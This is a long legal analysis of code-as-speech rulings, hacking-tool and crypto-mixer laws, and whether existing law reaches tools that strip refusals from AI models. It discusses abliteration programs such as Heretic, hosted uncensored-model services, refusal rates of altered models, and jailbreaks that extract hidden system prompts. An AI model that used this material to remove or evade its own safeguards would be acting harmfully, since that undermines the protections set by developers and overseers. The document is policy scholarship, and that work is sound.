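The Third Circuit's decision of 12 February 2026 made it harder to argue that code is speech. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation had challenged New Jersey's ban on sending printable gun files to unlicensed residents. They argued that all computer code is protected expression and that, even if it is not, their files would qualify under any test.

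Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but held that it does not cover purely functional code, meaning code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone seeking protection has to show that a law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas.

Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to music. She wrote that playing or composing music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate programmers' freedom of speech.

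The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information, and that the Supreme Court had treated sharing information as speech. Krause replied that those cases had depended on why somebody shared the information or why the government restricted it. She thought the files were more like navigational charts. An earlier court had distinguished an aeronautical chart, which pilots use much as they use a compass, from a book about mushrooms, which conveys ideas even if a reader relies on it to decide which mushrooms to eat.

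To decide whether the First Amendment covers particular code, a court in the Third Circuit must now consider:

- The technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code.
- How people use it in context.
- Who is communicating through it, and with whom.
- Whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both.
- What it communicates, if anything.

The plaintiffs lost because their complaint lacked the facts needed to apply this test. They listed many kinds of file, including some that New Jersey had not banned, such as plain-text notes on federal gun laws. They did not specify which files could program a printer, what each contained or how people used them. They asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but Krause treated that as a conclusion without supporting facts.

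The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add the missing details, and they had declined, so the Third Circuit upheld the permanent dismissal of their case. It did not decide whether printable gun files are speech or address scrutiny, prior restraint or overbreadth. Krause noted that design files might not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code. That is true for companies with good evidence that people use their code to communicate, but the ruling hurts anyone relying on the general claim that code is speech. The ruling also gives lower courts little guidance on how to weigh the five considerations against one another, so results will be hard to predict.

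### The petition and the Florida case

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026, and on 10 August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear it. Their lawyers' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) raises two questions. The first is about venue, because the Fifth Circuit had held that the case belonged in Texas and the New Jersey court had refused to send it back. The second is whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates, or whether the person sharing it must first show more.

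Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. They say a court should first treat communicative code as speech, and consider its function only when deciding whether the government may restrict it. They point out that the Supreme Court treats threats and incitement this way, despite their harmful effects. They also warn that the Third Circuit's approach would require plaintiffs to include expert-level technical detail in a complaint before they could collect evidence.

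The conflict with *Junger* is real, since Krause expressly rejected its reasoning. The claimed conflict with *Corley* is weaker, because the Second Circuit also held that some communication through code falls outside the First Amendment. Even under *Junger*, the petitioners would still have to identify files that New Jersey's law restricts, and Krause found that they had not.

New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The Court asked for a response on 24 September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). As of early December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

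A federal judge in Florida has since found the Third Circuit's five-part test persuasive. California sued CTRLPEW, a Florida company whose website links to gun designs, on 6 February. Five days later the company filed its own suit, calling its guides, photographs and design files "expressive works and technical instructions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). On 27 February the Florida judge denied CTRLPEW temporary protection because its complaint lacked the necessary facts.

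Unlike Defense Distributed, CTRLPEW revised its complaint and continued its case (*First Amended Complaint*, 2026). That case could therefore produce a ruling on the files themselves, which the New Jersey case did not.

### Are model weights speech?

None of these decisions concerned model weights. Serious debate over weights began in 2024, when a federal agency asked for comments on openly available models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion.

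Rozenshtein thinks there is no general right to distribute weights. The encryption cases protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to one another, but weights mainly determine how a machine turns an input into an output. He compares the short source code for a toy model, which a beginner could follow, with the model's weights, which would mean nothing even to an expert. Real models have billions of weights, and nobody learns much from them without running the model or analysing it by computer.

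He considers the objection that weights are scientific data, like the output of a seismograph, which is also hard to read. He answers that people use seismograph readings to describe the world, but mostly use weights to make a computer do something. Mark and Scher similarly think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights.

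One reply is that experts can learn more from weights than this argument assumes. The Second Circuit treated object code, which is also nearly unreadable, as covered by the First Amendment when one programmer shared it with another. Researchers now study weights closely, and Arditi and his colleagues traced refusal to a small part of a model's internal workings. A researcher who sends altered weights to a colleague to check such a finding is communicating a result. But most people who download an abliterated model want to run it, so this reply supports protection for scientific exchange much more than for mass distribution.

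Another reply is that a language model's function is expressive. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans mix structural details with artistic choices, but admit that separating the two may be harder for a model because its purpose is to produce language. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks that "code is speech" is too weak an argument and that courts should give weight to the fact that these are language models.

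The best replies to the objection that a model is not a person concern the people who use the model and those who shape it. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the right to receive information. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its authors had no First Amendment rights. On this view, the First Amendment can protect a model's output because the people who read it have a right to receive it.

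Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that the right to listen applies only to speech. They say a model's output is not speech because the model has no intentions, so nobody has a free-speech right to receive it. Mark and Scher partly disagree. They think courts will protect text that people create with a model, as an extension of the user's own speech, even when the result surprises the user.

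The law professor Peter Salib takes a position between these. He argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, but that the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen. For example, a city cannot ban loudspeakers without a good reason, even though a loudspeaker is not speech. This approach seems the most workable for removal tools because it allows regulation without treating a model as either a speaker or a mere machine.

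Rozenshtein also accepts that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. He compares it to a ban on selling a video game, which would restrict the game even though its object code is not speech. He thinks this will rarely matter, since most people use closed models or reach a model through the cloud. That answer works less well for altered models. Someone who wants one for lawful research cannot always use ChatGPT instead, because it refuses some requests. If a law banned both the files and the hosted services, that person would have no other way to use an altered model.

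Barthold also argues that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of posts as expressive. If a developer expresses something by training a model to refuse, a person who removes the refusals may be expressing disagreement. This argument is strongest against a law requiring every model to refuse requests on certain topics, and weaker for someone who runs an automatic program and uploads the result without making any other choice about what the model says.

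Among other critics of restrictions, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using open models. CDT (2024) says more cautiously that the government may need to tailor its rules to satisfy the amendment. CDT's claim is easier to defend because courts will probably refuse to treat every file of weights as speech, but may still ask whether a particular restriction affects what people can say, read or study.

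### How a ban would fare against each target

The First Amendment clearly covers a paper describing how a model's refusals work and how to remove them. Mark and Scher argue that a government that classified such research and barred its publication would be imposing a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think a court might give somewhat less protection to commercial research than to academic work. Arditi's paper has been public since 2024, so the government would also find it harder to argue that blocking a similar paper would prevent much harm.

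First Amendment protection for Heretic, a safeguard-removal program, could depend heavily on where a case is heard. In the Sixth Circuit, its published source code would count as speech from the start. In the Third Circuit, its developer would need evidence that programmers read the code to understand the method, suggest changes or test claims about it. The program's public GitHub page would help, since people use the site to do all of those things. A version that ordinary users ran with one click, without seeing the code, would have a weaker claim to protection.

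If the First Amendment covers the program, a law targeting what it does to a model would face intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*. The government could claim an important interest in preventing help with weapons or cyberattacks, but it would also have to show that the harm is real and that the ban would reduce it. Heretic's developer could reply that free copies are widely available and that most users have lawful purposes. A court might still accept the government's case, as the Second Circuit did for DeCSS, but the government would need better evidence than a demonstration that a modified model gives alarming answers.

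A modified model's weights are less readable than source code, so their distributor would probably find it harder to prove that the First Amendment covers them. The statute's definition of what it bans could help the distributor. If a law banned any model that answers questions about explosives, drugs or hacking, a judge might see it as restricting the topics people can read about, and apply strict scrutiny. A law against removing a manufacturer's protection, whatever the topic, would look more like section 1201.

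Abliteration.ai is a hosted service that sells access to a working product, and *Green* treated selling circumvention technology as conduct. Rules on identity checks, record-keeping or sales to particular customers would therefore be easier to defend than a rule against publishing code. But customers also use the service to write and find information, so a complete ban would raise the question of users' rights that Salib and Barthold discuss, and a court might require the government to consider a narrower rule first.

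### Why a publishing licence is more exposed than a sales ban

A licence requirement stops people from publishing until an official approves. They may abandon the project rather than wait, and an official who dislikes the publisher can delay without giving a reason. A ban on selling a service leaves people free to write about it, and a court reviews a particular sale afterward.

The courts in *Bernstein* and *Green* applied the same licensing test and reached opposite results. Each asked whether the rule had "a close enough nexus to expression" to create a danger of censorship. The Ninth Circuit panel saw that danger in the encryption rules because they required a scientist to get permission before sharing source code with colleagues. The D.C. Circuit held that Section 1201's exemption process, which determines who may get past a digital lock, "is not a speech-licensing scheme", as Mondaq's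 *DMCA Survives Another First Amendment Challenge* reports.

A rule requiring a licence to post a removal program would be closer to the licensing rule in *Bernstein*, especially if officials could refuse on vague grounds. The Commerce Department's licence for posting gun files has the same weakness. The Third Circuit did not resolve that issue because the New Jersey law before it is a criminal ban, not a licensing rule.

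Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could survive a First Amendment challenge if courts treated it as what they call an administrative prior restraint. Such a system would need clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court. These protections would make it much more defensible than the State Department's old encryption system, which had no deadline and no court review. Providing them for every program and altered model that somebody wanted to post would also take time and money.

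A ban on distribution can raise free-speech problems even if it doesn't involve a licensing requirement. New Jersey defines "distribute" to include publishing, displaying, sharing and advertising, whether or not anyone pays. A law on removal tools that copied this definition might make it a crime to show a program's source code during a conference talk. A ban limited to selling access, or to supplying a working tool for money, would affect far less communication.

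Officials' statements could also make a law harder to defend. According to Blackman and Flores, when New Jersey's governor signed the gun-file law, the state's attorney general named Cody Wilson and warned, "we will come after you". Wilson is an outspoken opponent of gun control, so the remark could support a claim that the state was punishing his views. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, publicly calls refusal training "censorship", so if a legislator promised to silence him, a ban on his program would be harder to defend as a neutral rule about software.

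### Where vagueness could sink a statute

A criminal law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it gives the authorities no real standard for enforcing it. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's phrase "may be used" failed this test, because a file that one programmer could use might be useless to another.

Krause disagreed. The statute covers digital models and similar instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or part. Whether a file can do that may be hard to prove, but it is a question of fact, and prosecutors have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. A law is vague when it bases guilt on "wholly subjective judgments" without anything to narrow them, not when a violation is hard to prove.

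A law against removing "safeguards" from a model could easily create that danger. A printer either can or can't make a working part from a file, but people disagree about which requests to a model are harmful. A ban on "uncensored" models would also leave distributors guessing how many requests a model must refuse to comply.

New Jersey's phrase "may be used" might be clear enough to survive a vagueness challenge, but a law that copied it would also cover many lawful tools. Developers use general training software to adapt models for customer service, medicine and other ordinary work, and the same software can weaken refusals. A ban on programs "primarily designed" to remove refusals would be narrower. The Supreme Court upheld similar wording in 1994, in a federal law against selling drug paraphernalia.

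Legislators could instead require that an altered model be compared with its original version on a published list of questions, and ban the altered version if it refused fewer than 10% of them. The altered GLM-5.3 that refuses 7.5% of harmful requests would be illegal if it got the same score on the official list, while a version that refused 11% would be legal, although it might be almost as dangerous. The list would give distributors fair notice, but it would also name the subjects that a model must decline to discuss. The more precisely the law named them, the more easily a challenger could argue that it regulated content and was therefore subject to strict scrutiny.

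## How do laws on hacking tools and cryptocurrency mixers separate lawful from unlawful use?

Laws on hacking tools mostly separate lawful from unlawful use by intent. They punish people who make, supply or obtain a program to commit a crime, and spare those who use the same program to test a computer system with its owner's permission. Export controls and financial sanctions have separated the two less well. A 2013 international control on "intrusion software" threatened the work of people who find and fix security flaws, and the United States took more than eight years to put a workable version into force. American sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments, failed in court because nobody owned the code. A jury still convicted one of its founders over the business he ran in connection with the program.

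Companies pay penetration testers to break into their computers and report the weaknesses before criminals find them. Testers need many of the programs that criminals use. If a tester and a criminal download the same program, their files are identical, so a law that treats the two people differently has to rely on something other than the program itself.

### One treaty and two national laws

The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention on cybercrime for signature in November 2001. The United States, Canada and Japan also signed it. Under Article 6, countries that join the convention must make it a crime to produce, sell, distribute or obtain for use a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" a computer crime, such as breaking into a system or damaging data. The offender must also act "with intent that it be used" for such a crime. The article does not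 cover "authorised testing" or the protection of a computer system.

The word "primarily" was a compromise. The drafters feared that prosecutors could almost never prove that a program was exclusively for crime. They also decided against covering every program and relying on the defendant's intent alone. According to their explanatory report, the final wording would usually exclude dual-use devices. Germany's constitutional court quotes that passage in *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), its ruling on the German version of the offence.

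Britain took the approach the drafters had rejected. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers "any article", including programs and electronic data, whatever it was designed to do. The current text, *Computer misuse offences*, makes it a crime to make or supply an article "intending it to be used" for a computer crime, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for one. Obtaining a tool is a crime only if the person intends to use it to commit or assist a computer crime, or acts "with a view to" its supply for that purpose. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

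The wording on belief causes defenders the most trouble. Someone who posts a popular testing program online can be fairly sure that at least one of its thousands of users will commit a crime with it, and section 3A does not make clear whether that belief is enough for an offence. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, tells its lawyers to consider whether a program has many legitimate users and is sold through ordinary channels. This guidance makes a charge against an honest toolmaker unlikely, but the Act itself does not provide that protection.

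As originally worded in 2006, *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences* made it an offence to obtain a tool only if the person planned for somebody to supply it onward. A criminal who downloaded a tool for personal use committed no offence under this provision until Parliament amended it in 2015.

Liability under Germany's section 202c, in force since August 2007, depends mainly on the program's purpose. The section applies to anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing computer programs whose purpose is to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence was originally one year. German legislators left out both the treaty's word "primarily" and its exception for authorised testing, which alarmed the country's security industry.

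### How the German court narrowed section 202c

The German government had explained its bill in two ways that are hard to reconcile. At first it said that a program could be covered if crime was only one of its objective purposes. After the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, objected that the offence was very broad, the government replied that it did not cover dual-use tools at all. Parliament's legal committee agreed, but the text stayed the same, and the committee wrote in its report that courts should interpret the section in line with Article 6.

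Three people then complained to the constitutional court that the law might make criminals of them. One managed a company that ran penetration tests, sometimes with malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. The second, a Berlin professor, gave students security tools through a website open to anyone and knew that a few students had misused them. The tools included nmap, which gathers information about computers on a network. The third, a Linux user, feared that merely installing nmap was illegal. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that nobody can assign a program a single purpose, because its purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it.

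In its decision of 18 May 2009, the Bundesverfassungsgericht gave "purpose" a narrow meaning. Section 202c covers a program only if its developer wrote or modified it intending to use it for the listed crimes, and only if that intention is visible from outside. The evidence might be the program's design, or marketing clearly aimed at illegal use, much like the marketing ground in section 1201. Being suitable for hacking, or even especially suitable, is not enough. The judges thought a broader reading would stretch a criminal law beyond its wording, which the German constitution forbids. Tools like nmap were therefore outside the offence.

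The company's malicious programs could still fall under the offence because of where they came from and how people distributed them. For these programs, the court relied on the defendant's state of mind. Most legal commentators thought a person was preparing a crime if they expected somebody to commit one with the program and accepted that outcome. Even on that view, prosecutors need concrete facts to prove that the person accepted it. A tester whose client has agreed to the test is not preparing a crime, even if other visitors to the same forum probably are.

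The court declined to take any of the three complainants' cases because the law, correctly interpreted, did not affect them. It narrowed the law in its reasons for declining, but left the ordinary criminal courts to decide what counts as visible evidence of a developer's intention. Four years later, a draft text for a Bundestag (2013) inquiry referred to continuing uncertainty in security companies and universities, and recommended evaluating the hacking offences and, if necessary, clarifying their wording.

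### Researchers without permission

The German decision protects a tester who has a contract, but not a researcher who notices a flaw in a stranger's website and checks it without permission, because that researcher may be committing the underlying offence of unauthorised access.

Governments have begun to address good-faith security research separately. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge it under the main federal hacking law. That instruction can change with the administration, and it does not stop private lawsuits. Germany's justice ministry drafted a statutory exemption in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed that month and the draft did not pass before the next election.

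In December 2025, Portugal enacted an exemption that protects researchers who report a flaw promptly, do only what is needed to find it, and seek no profit beyond their ordinary pay. The same month Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act.

### The export control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that had limited mass-market encryption in 1998, added "intrusion software" to its control lists. European companies had been selling governments programs for secretly monitoring phones and computers, and some of those governments had used them against dissidents.

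The members defined intrusion software by its technique. It had to be designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and it had to either extract or alter data or change how a program ran so that the program carried out instructions from outside. The members controlled products for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

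Unlike Article 6, this definition had no test of criminal purpose or authorisation, and defenders use the same techniques as attackers. Researchers often write an exploit, a short program that takes advantage of a flaw, to convince a software company that the flaw is serious. Explaining the exploit to a foreign company could count as exporting controlled knowledge.

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published its draft rule, which would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. The department proposed to refuse most applications for products that could exploit flaws unknown to a software's maker. Even talking to a foreign colleague in the same office might have needed a licence. The department received more than 260 comments, many from security companies and researchers. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Japan's version of the control had a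 practical effect that autumn, when HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because complying was difficult.

In 2016 the American government decided to renegotiate the control instead of finishing its draft. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technical knowledge exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) or "cyber incident response". They also changed a broad reference to operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which better describes what an attacker's equipment does, and added a separate exclusion for ordinary software updaters.

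The United States issued a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. Its License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports is a standing permission for companies to send most of the controlled products to most destinations. The exception is not available for countries such as Iran and North Korea, and it restricts sales to government customers in many others, including China and Russia. Exporters also cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the product on a system without the owner's authorisation. This condition and the 2017 exemptions added the tests of purpose and authorisation that the 2013 text lacked.

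The publication exclusion still applies, so the free program in the example needs no export licence, no matter who downloads it. The control therefore falls mainly on companies that sell unpublished products.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

Cryptocurrency payments appear on a public ledger called a blockchain, so anyone who can connect an address to a person can follow that person's payments. Mixers make those payments harder to trace. Tornado Cash, which its developers released on the Ethereum network in 2019, uses small automatic programs called smart contracts. A user sends, for example, 100 Ether (Ethereum's currency) to a pool and receives a secret key. Later the user enters the key and the program pays 100 Ether to a different address. An observer could easily link the two addresses if the pool had only one user, but not if it had thousands.

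The Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) explains that people had good and bad reasons to use the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash. One user wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. Nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 had links to laundering.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash because of the North Korean transactions. Americans could still study its open-source code, but they could not make payments through the mixer for any reason. Six users sued. The Treasury had acted under a 1977 statute that lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the mixer's pool programs were not property because nobody could own them.

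The developers could originally change those programs, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to alter the programs, remove them or keep anyone from using them. The government argued that the programs were a kind of contract, and the trial judge had compared them to a vending machine. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. It also rejected the argument that the programs were a service, describing them as a tool that people use in performing one.

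The sanctions had not stopped the programs from running, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The sanctions therefore mainly affected people willing to obey them. Judge Don Willett recognised the drawbacks of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions system, but wrote that only Congress could change the statute.

This ruling did not create a right to publish or run code. The users lost a First Amendment claim in the trial court and did not appeal it. The Fifth Circuit also left open whether the organisation behind Tornado Cash could face sanctions. The law firm BCLP, in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, notes that the court's reasoning would not seem to protect a group that keeps some control over its network. Keeping a program upgradeable may expose it to sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces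 a Blockchain Development Rethink*. That risk gives developers a reason to give up the control they would need to stop abuse.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025) reports that the department cited "novel legal and policy issues". One of the developers, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025). The department argued that the lawsuit was now moot, but the users still wanted a judgment, according to *A Whirlwind of Change* by the law firm Paul Hastings. In April, the trial judge declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the department from enforcing them.

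### Roman Storm's split verdict

In a separate criminal case, a New York jury convicted Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm on 6 August 2025 of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025).

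*Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, does not mention the deadlock, but it lists the evidence prosecutors considered important, very little of which concerns what the code could do. Storm and his partners paid for infrastructure, advertised untraceable payments and took out more than $12 million in profit. Storm also knew of specific crimes. Tornado Cash moved hundreds of millions of dollars stolen in the Ronin hack, and he kept the service going after the FBI had publicly blamed a North Korean group for the theft.

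Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) advises developers and operators of mixers to find out whether they need a licence. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because a licence would not have answered the accusation Storm faced at trial. Prosecutors had already dropped their claim that he failed to register the business, and relied instead on his knowledge that it was moving criminal money. The jury's deadlock is hard to interpret because jurors do not give reasons. They may all have believed that Storm knew about the criminals but disagreed about whether he had agreed to help them.

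Later that August a senior Justice Department official said that merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime, but a court would not have to follow that statement of policy. In September 2025 Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. The deadlock on the other two charges left prosecutors free to try them again. Dutch judges had been less sympathetic to the argument that the software ran by itself, and in May 2024 they sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years for money laundering.

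Cases against the operator of an ordinary mixing service are simpler. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found that the case was properly brought in Washington and that reliable forensic evidence connected him to the service. Prosecutors had to prove who ran Bitcoin Fog without having to show that anyone could own its code.

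### What would a prosecutor have to prove?

The table below shows how the law would treat the tester and the criminal if they downloaded the same published program. The last row assumes that the government could lawfully put the program itself on a sanctions list.

| Approach | Tester | Criminal | What the government must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | No offence | Offence only if the program is mainly for crime | The program's main purpose and the person's intent |
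| UK section 3A | No offence | Offence, whatever the program | Intent to commit or assist a computer crime with it |
| German section 202c | No offence | Offence only if the developer's criminal aim is visible | The developer's aim, and that the person was preparing a crime |
| US intrusion-software rule | No licence needed | No licence needed | Nothing, because the program is public |
| Sanctions on the program | May not use it | May not use it | That the person dealt with it |

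If the program is a dual-use tool like nmap, only the British law applies to the criminal as soon as he downloads it. German police would have to wait for an attempted break-in or find some other offence. The British law does this by putting more risk on whoever supplied the program. Neither approach is clearly better, but Germany's section 202c, as the court interpreted it, is safer for toolmakers, while Britain's section 3A is more useful against someone the police already suspect.

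A record of the download would look the same for the tester and the criminal. To convict the criminal, a prosecutor would need something like messages naming a target, an agreement to sell stolen data, or signs of attempts to break into systems without the owners' consent. The tester could produce a contract listing the client's systems and the test dates. Against a supplier, the best evidence would be advertising aimed at criminals, or proof that the supplier learned of a particular crime and kept helping the people responsible.

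Police usually find evidence of intent after an attack or on a device they have seized, so intent-based offences are better at punishing misuse than at keeping a tool scarce. The Chaos Computer Club told the German court that section 202c had not significantly reduced criminals' access to hacking programs, which were still available from abroad. The club opposed the law, but the testing company found its malicious software on forums, which supports the club's claim.

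Permission would be much less useful for judging users of safeguard-removal tools. A company can consent to a test of its network, but someone who alters an open-weight model on their own computer is not breaking into anyone's system. A prosecutor would have to prove what that person intended to do with the model's answers.

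## Which laws already reach tools that remove refusals from AI models?

Hardly any existing law covers a general-purpose removal tool. In the United States, Section 1201 bans circumvention tools, but the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that a refusal is probably not the kind of lock the section protects. American export rules do not cover published programs and weights. Whether the European Union regulates someone who modifies a model depends mainly on how much computing power they used, and removing refusals takes very little. Some laws do ban tools made for particular crimes, such as generating sexual images of children. A company that rents out an altered model faces more legal risk than a programmer who gives a tool away.

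| Law | Publishing a removal program | Altering a model and sharing it | Renting out an altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Model licences | Not covered | Sometimes a breach | Sometimes a breach |
| US export rules | Not covered once public | Not covered once public | Possibly covered, depending on the answers |
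| EU rules on general-purpose models | Not covered | Only after very large retraining | Only after very large retraining |
| Bans by purpose | Only if made for the banned use | Only if adapted for the banned use | Only if adapted for the banned use |

### Does a refusal control access to a copyrighted work?

Removing a refusal arguably fits section 1201's definition of circumvention, but the refusal must also be a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Such a measure, in ordinary operation, requires people to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get at the work. The scrambling on a DVD qualified because a player needed keys. A person who has downloaded an open-weight model already has the whole file and can read every number in it. Refusal training affects which answers the model gives, and no key switches it off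 for authorised users.

The Copyright Office considered a similar question in its 2024 round of exemptions. Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to get past access controls on generative AI models to study their biases, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for security researchers, wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including research on discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful answers.

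The DVD Copy Control Association, which had sued over DeCSS in 1999, opposed them. It and another licensing body argued that getting past a model's safety guardrails gives a person no additional access to the copyrighted work. That is also the best argument the maker of a removal tool could make under section 1201.

In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, who headed the U.S. Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian of Congress adopted all her recommendations that October, according to the office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

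Perlmutter gave two main reasons. One was that section 1201 had not caused the researchers' problems. They complained of suspended accounts, limits on how many questions they could ask, and models that changed without notice during a study. According to the final rule, quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, these problems came from "third-party control of online platforms". An exemption from copyright law would not require companies to restore suspended accounts.

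Perlmutter's other reason, which matters more for removal tools, was that the researchers' methods probably did not violate section 1201. Most federal trial courts have held that logging in with a valid password is not circumvention, even if the user has no permission to use that password. She applied this reasoning to banned researchers who open new accounts. She also found that a rate limit only requires users to wait.

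She divided guardrails into filters that check questions and answers, hidden instructions that the operator adds to a user's question, and training that changes the model itself. She argued that none of them controls access, because people do not have to supply anything special to get an answer. They can word a question in almost unlimited ways that the guardrails will let through. The line between allowed and forbidden questions is also blurred. In one test she cited, a set of filters blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones.

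Perlmutter then briefly discussed fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. Researchers had shown that this can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes by accident. She wrote that the earlier safety training was "unlikely to be an effective control", partly because harmless fine-tuning could weaken it. Removal programs generally work differently, but they also alter the effects of that training, so her reasoning should apply to them.

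In the DeCSS case, Judge Kaplan rejected a similar argument from the defence, that CSS was too weak to count. His ruling weakens the part of Perlmutter's reasoning that relies on guardrails failing, but not her main point, because nobody needs a key to use a model that refuses some requests.

### How far the 2024 finding goes

Courts do not have to follow the Register's view. Perlmutter also described the evidence as thin, and she limited her analysis to systems that a company runs for its users, such as ChatGPT. The supporters identified no research on open-weight models that section 1201 had hindered. According to one study they cited, researchers favour Meta's open models because they can test them on their own machines without losing an account. If refusals in a hosted model do not control access, refusals in a downloaded one almost certainly do not either.

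The office also noted that nobody has conclusively established whether copyright protects AI models. If it does not, section 1201 would have no copyrighted work to protect, except perhaps the software packaged with the weights.

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, disagreed with Perlmutter on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions, which operators often train the model not to reveal, would be circumvention. This claim is stronger than most because the refusal keeps a particular text from the user, and that text might be copyrighted.

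A publisher could make a related argument under section 1201's other ban, which covers tools that defeat copy controls. Some models refuse to reproduce song lyrics or long passages from books, and a tool that removes every refusal removes those too. But the publisher would have to show that the refusal counts as a copy control and that the tool meets one of the section's three grounds for liability. A programmer who built the tool to make a model discuss drugs or weapons would have a good argument that it meets none of them.

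The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the office's refusal to grant an exemption as good news, because the office made clear that common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. This reading is fair, since Perlmutter herself worried that an exemption might imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law, when they probably were not. Her reasoning also helps toolmakers more than an exemption would have. An exemption protects only users, but if model refusals fall outside section 1201, its ban on supplying tools does not apply either.

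In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office issued its proposed rule on 28 October 2026 and sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters have until 7 December to file their evidence, and opponents until 22 February 2027. The office plans to keep every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider after objections. The good-faith security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030.

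### Model licences

A developer can use a model's licence to forbid the removal of safety measures. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.3, for example, prohibits intentionally removing them. Other developers give up that option, as Z.ai did when it released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute the files as long as they keep the copyright notice.

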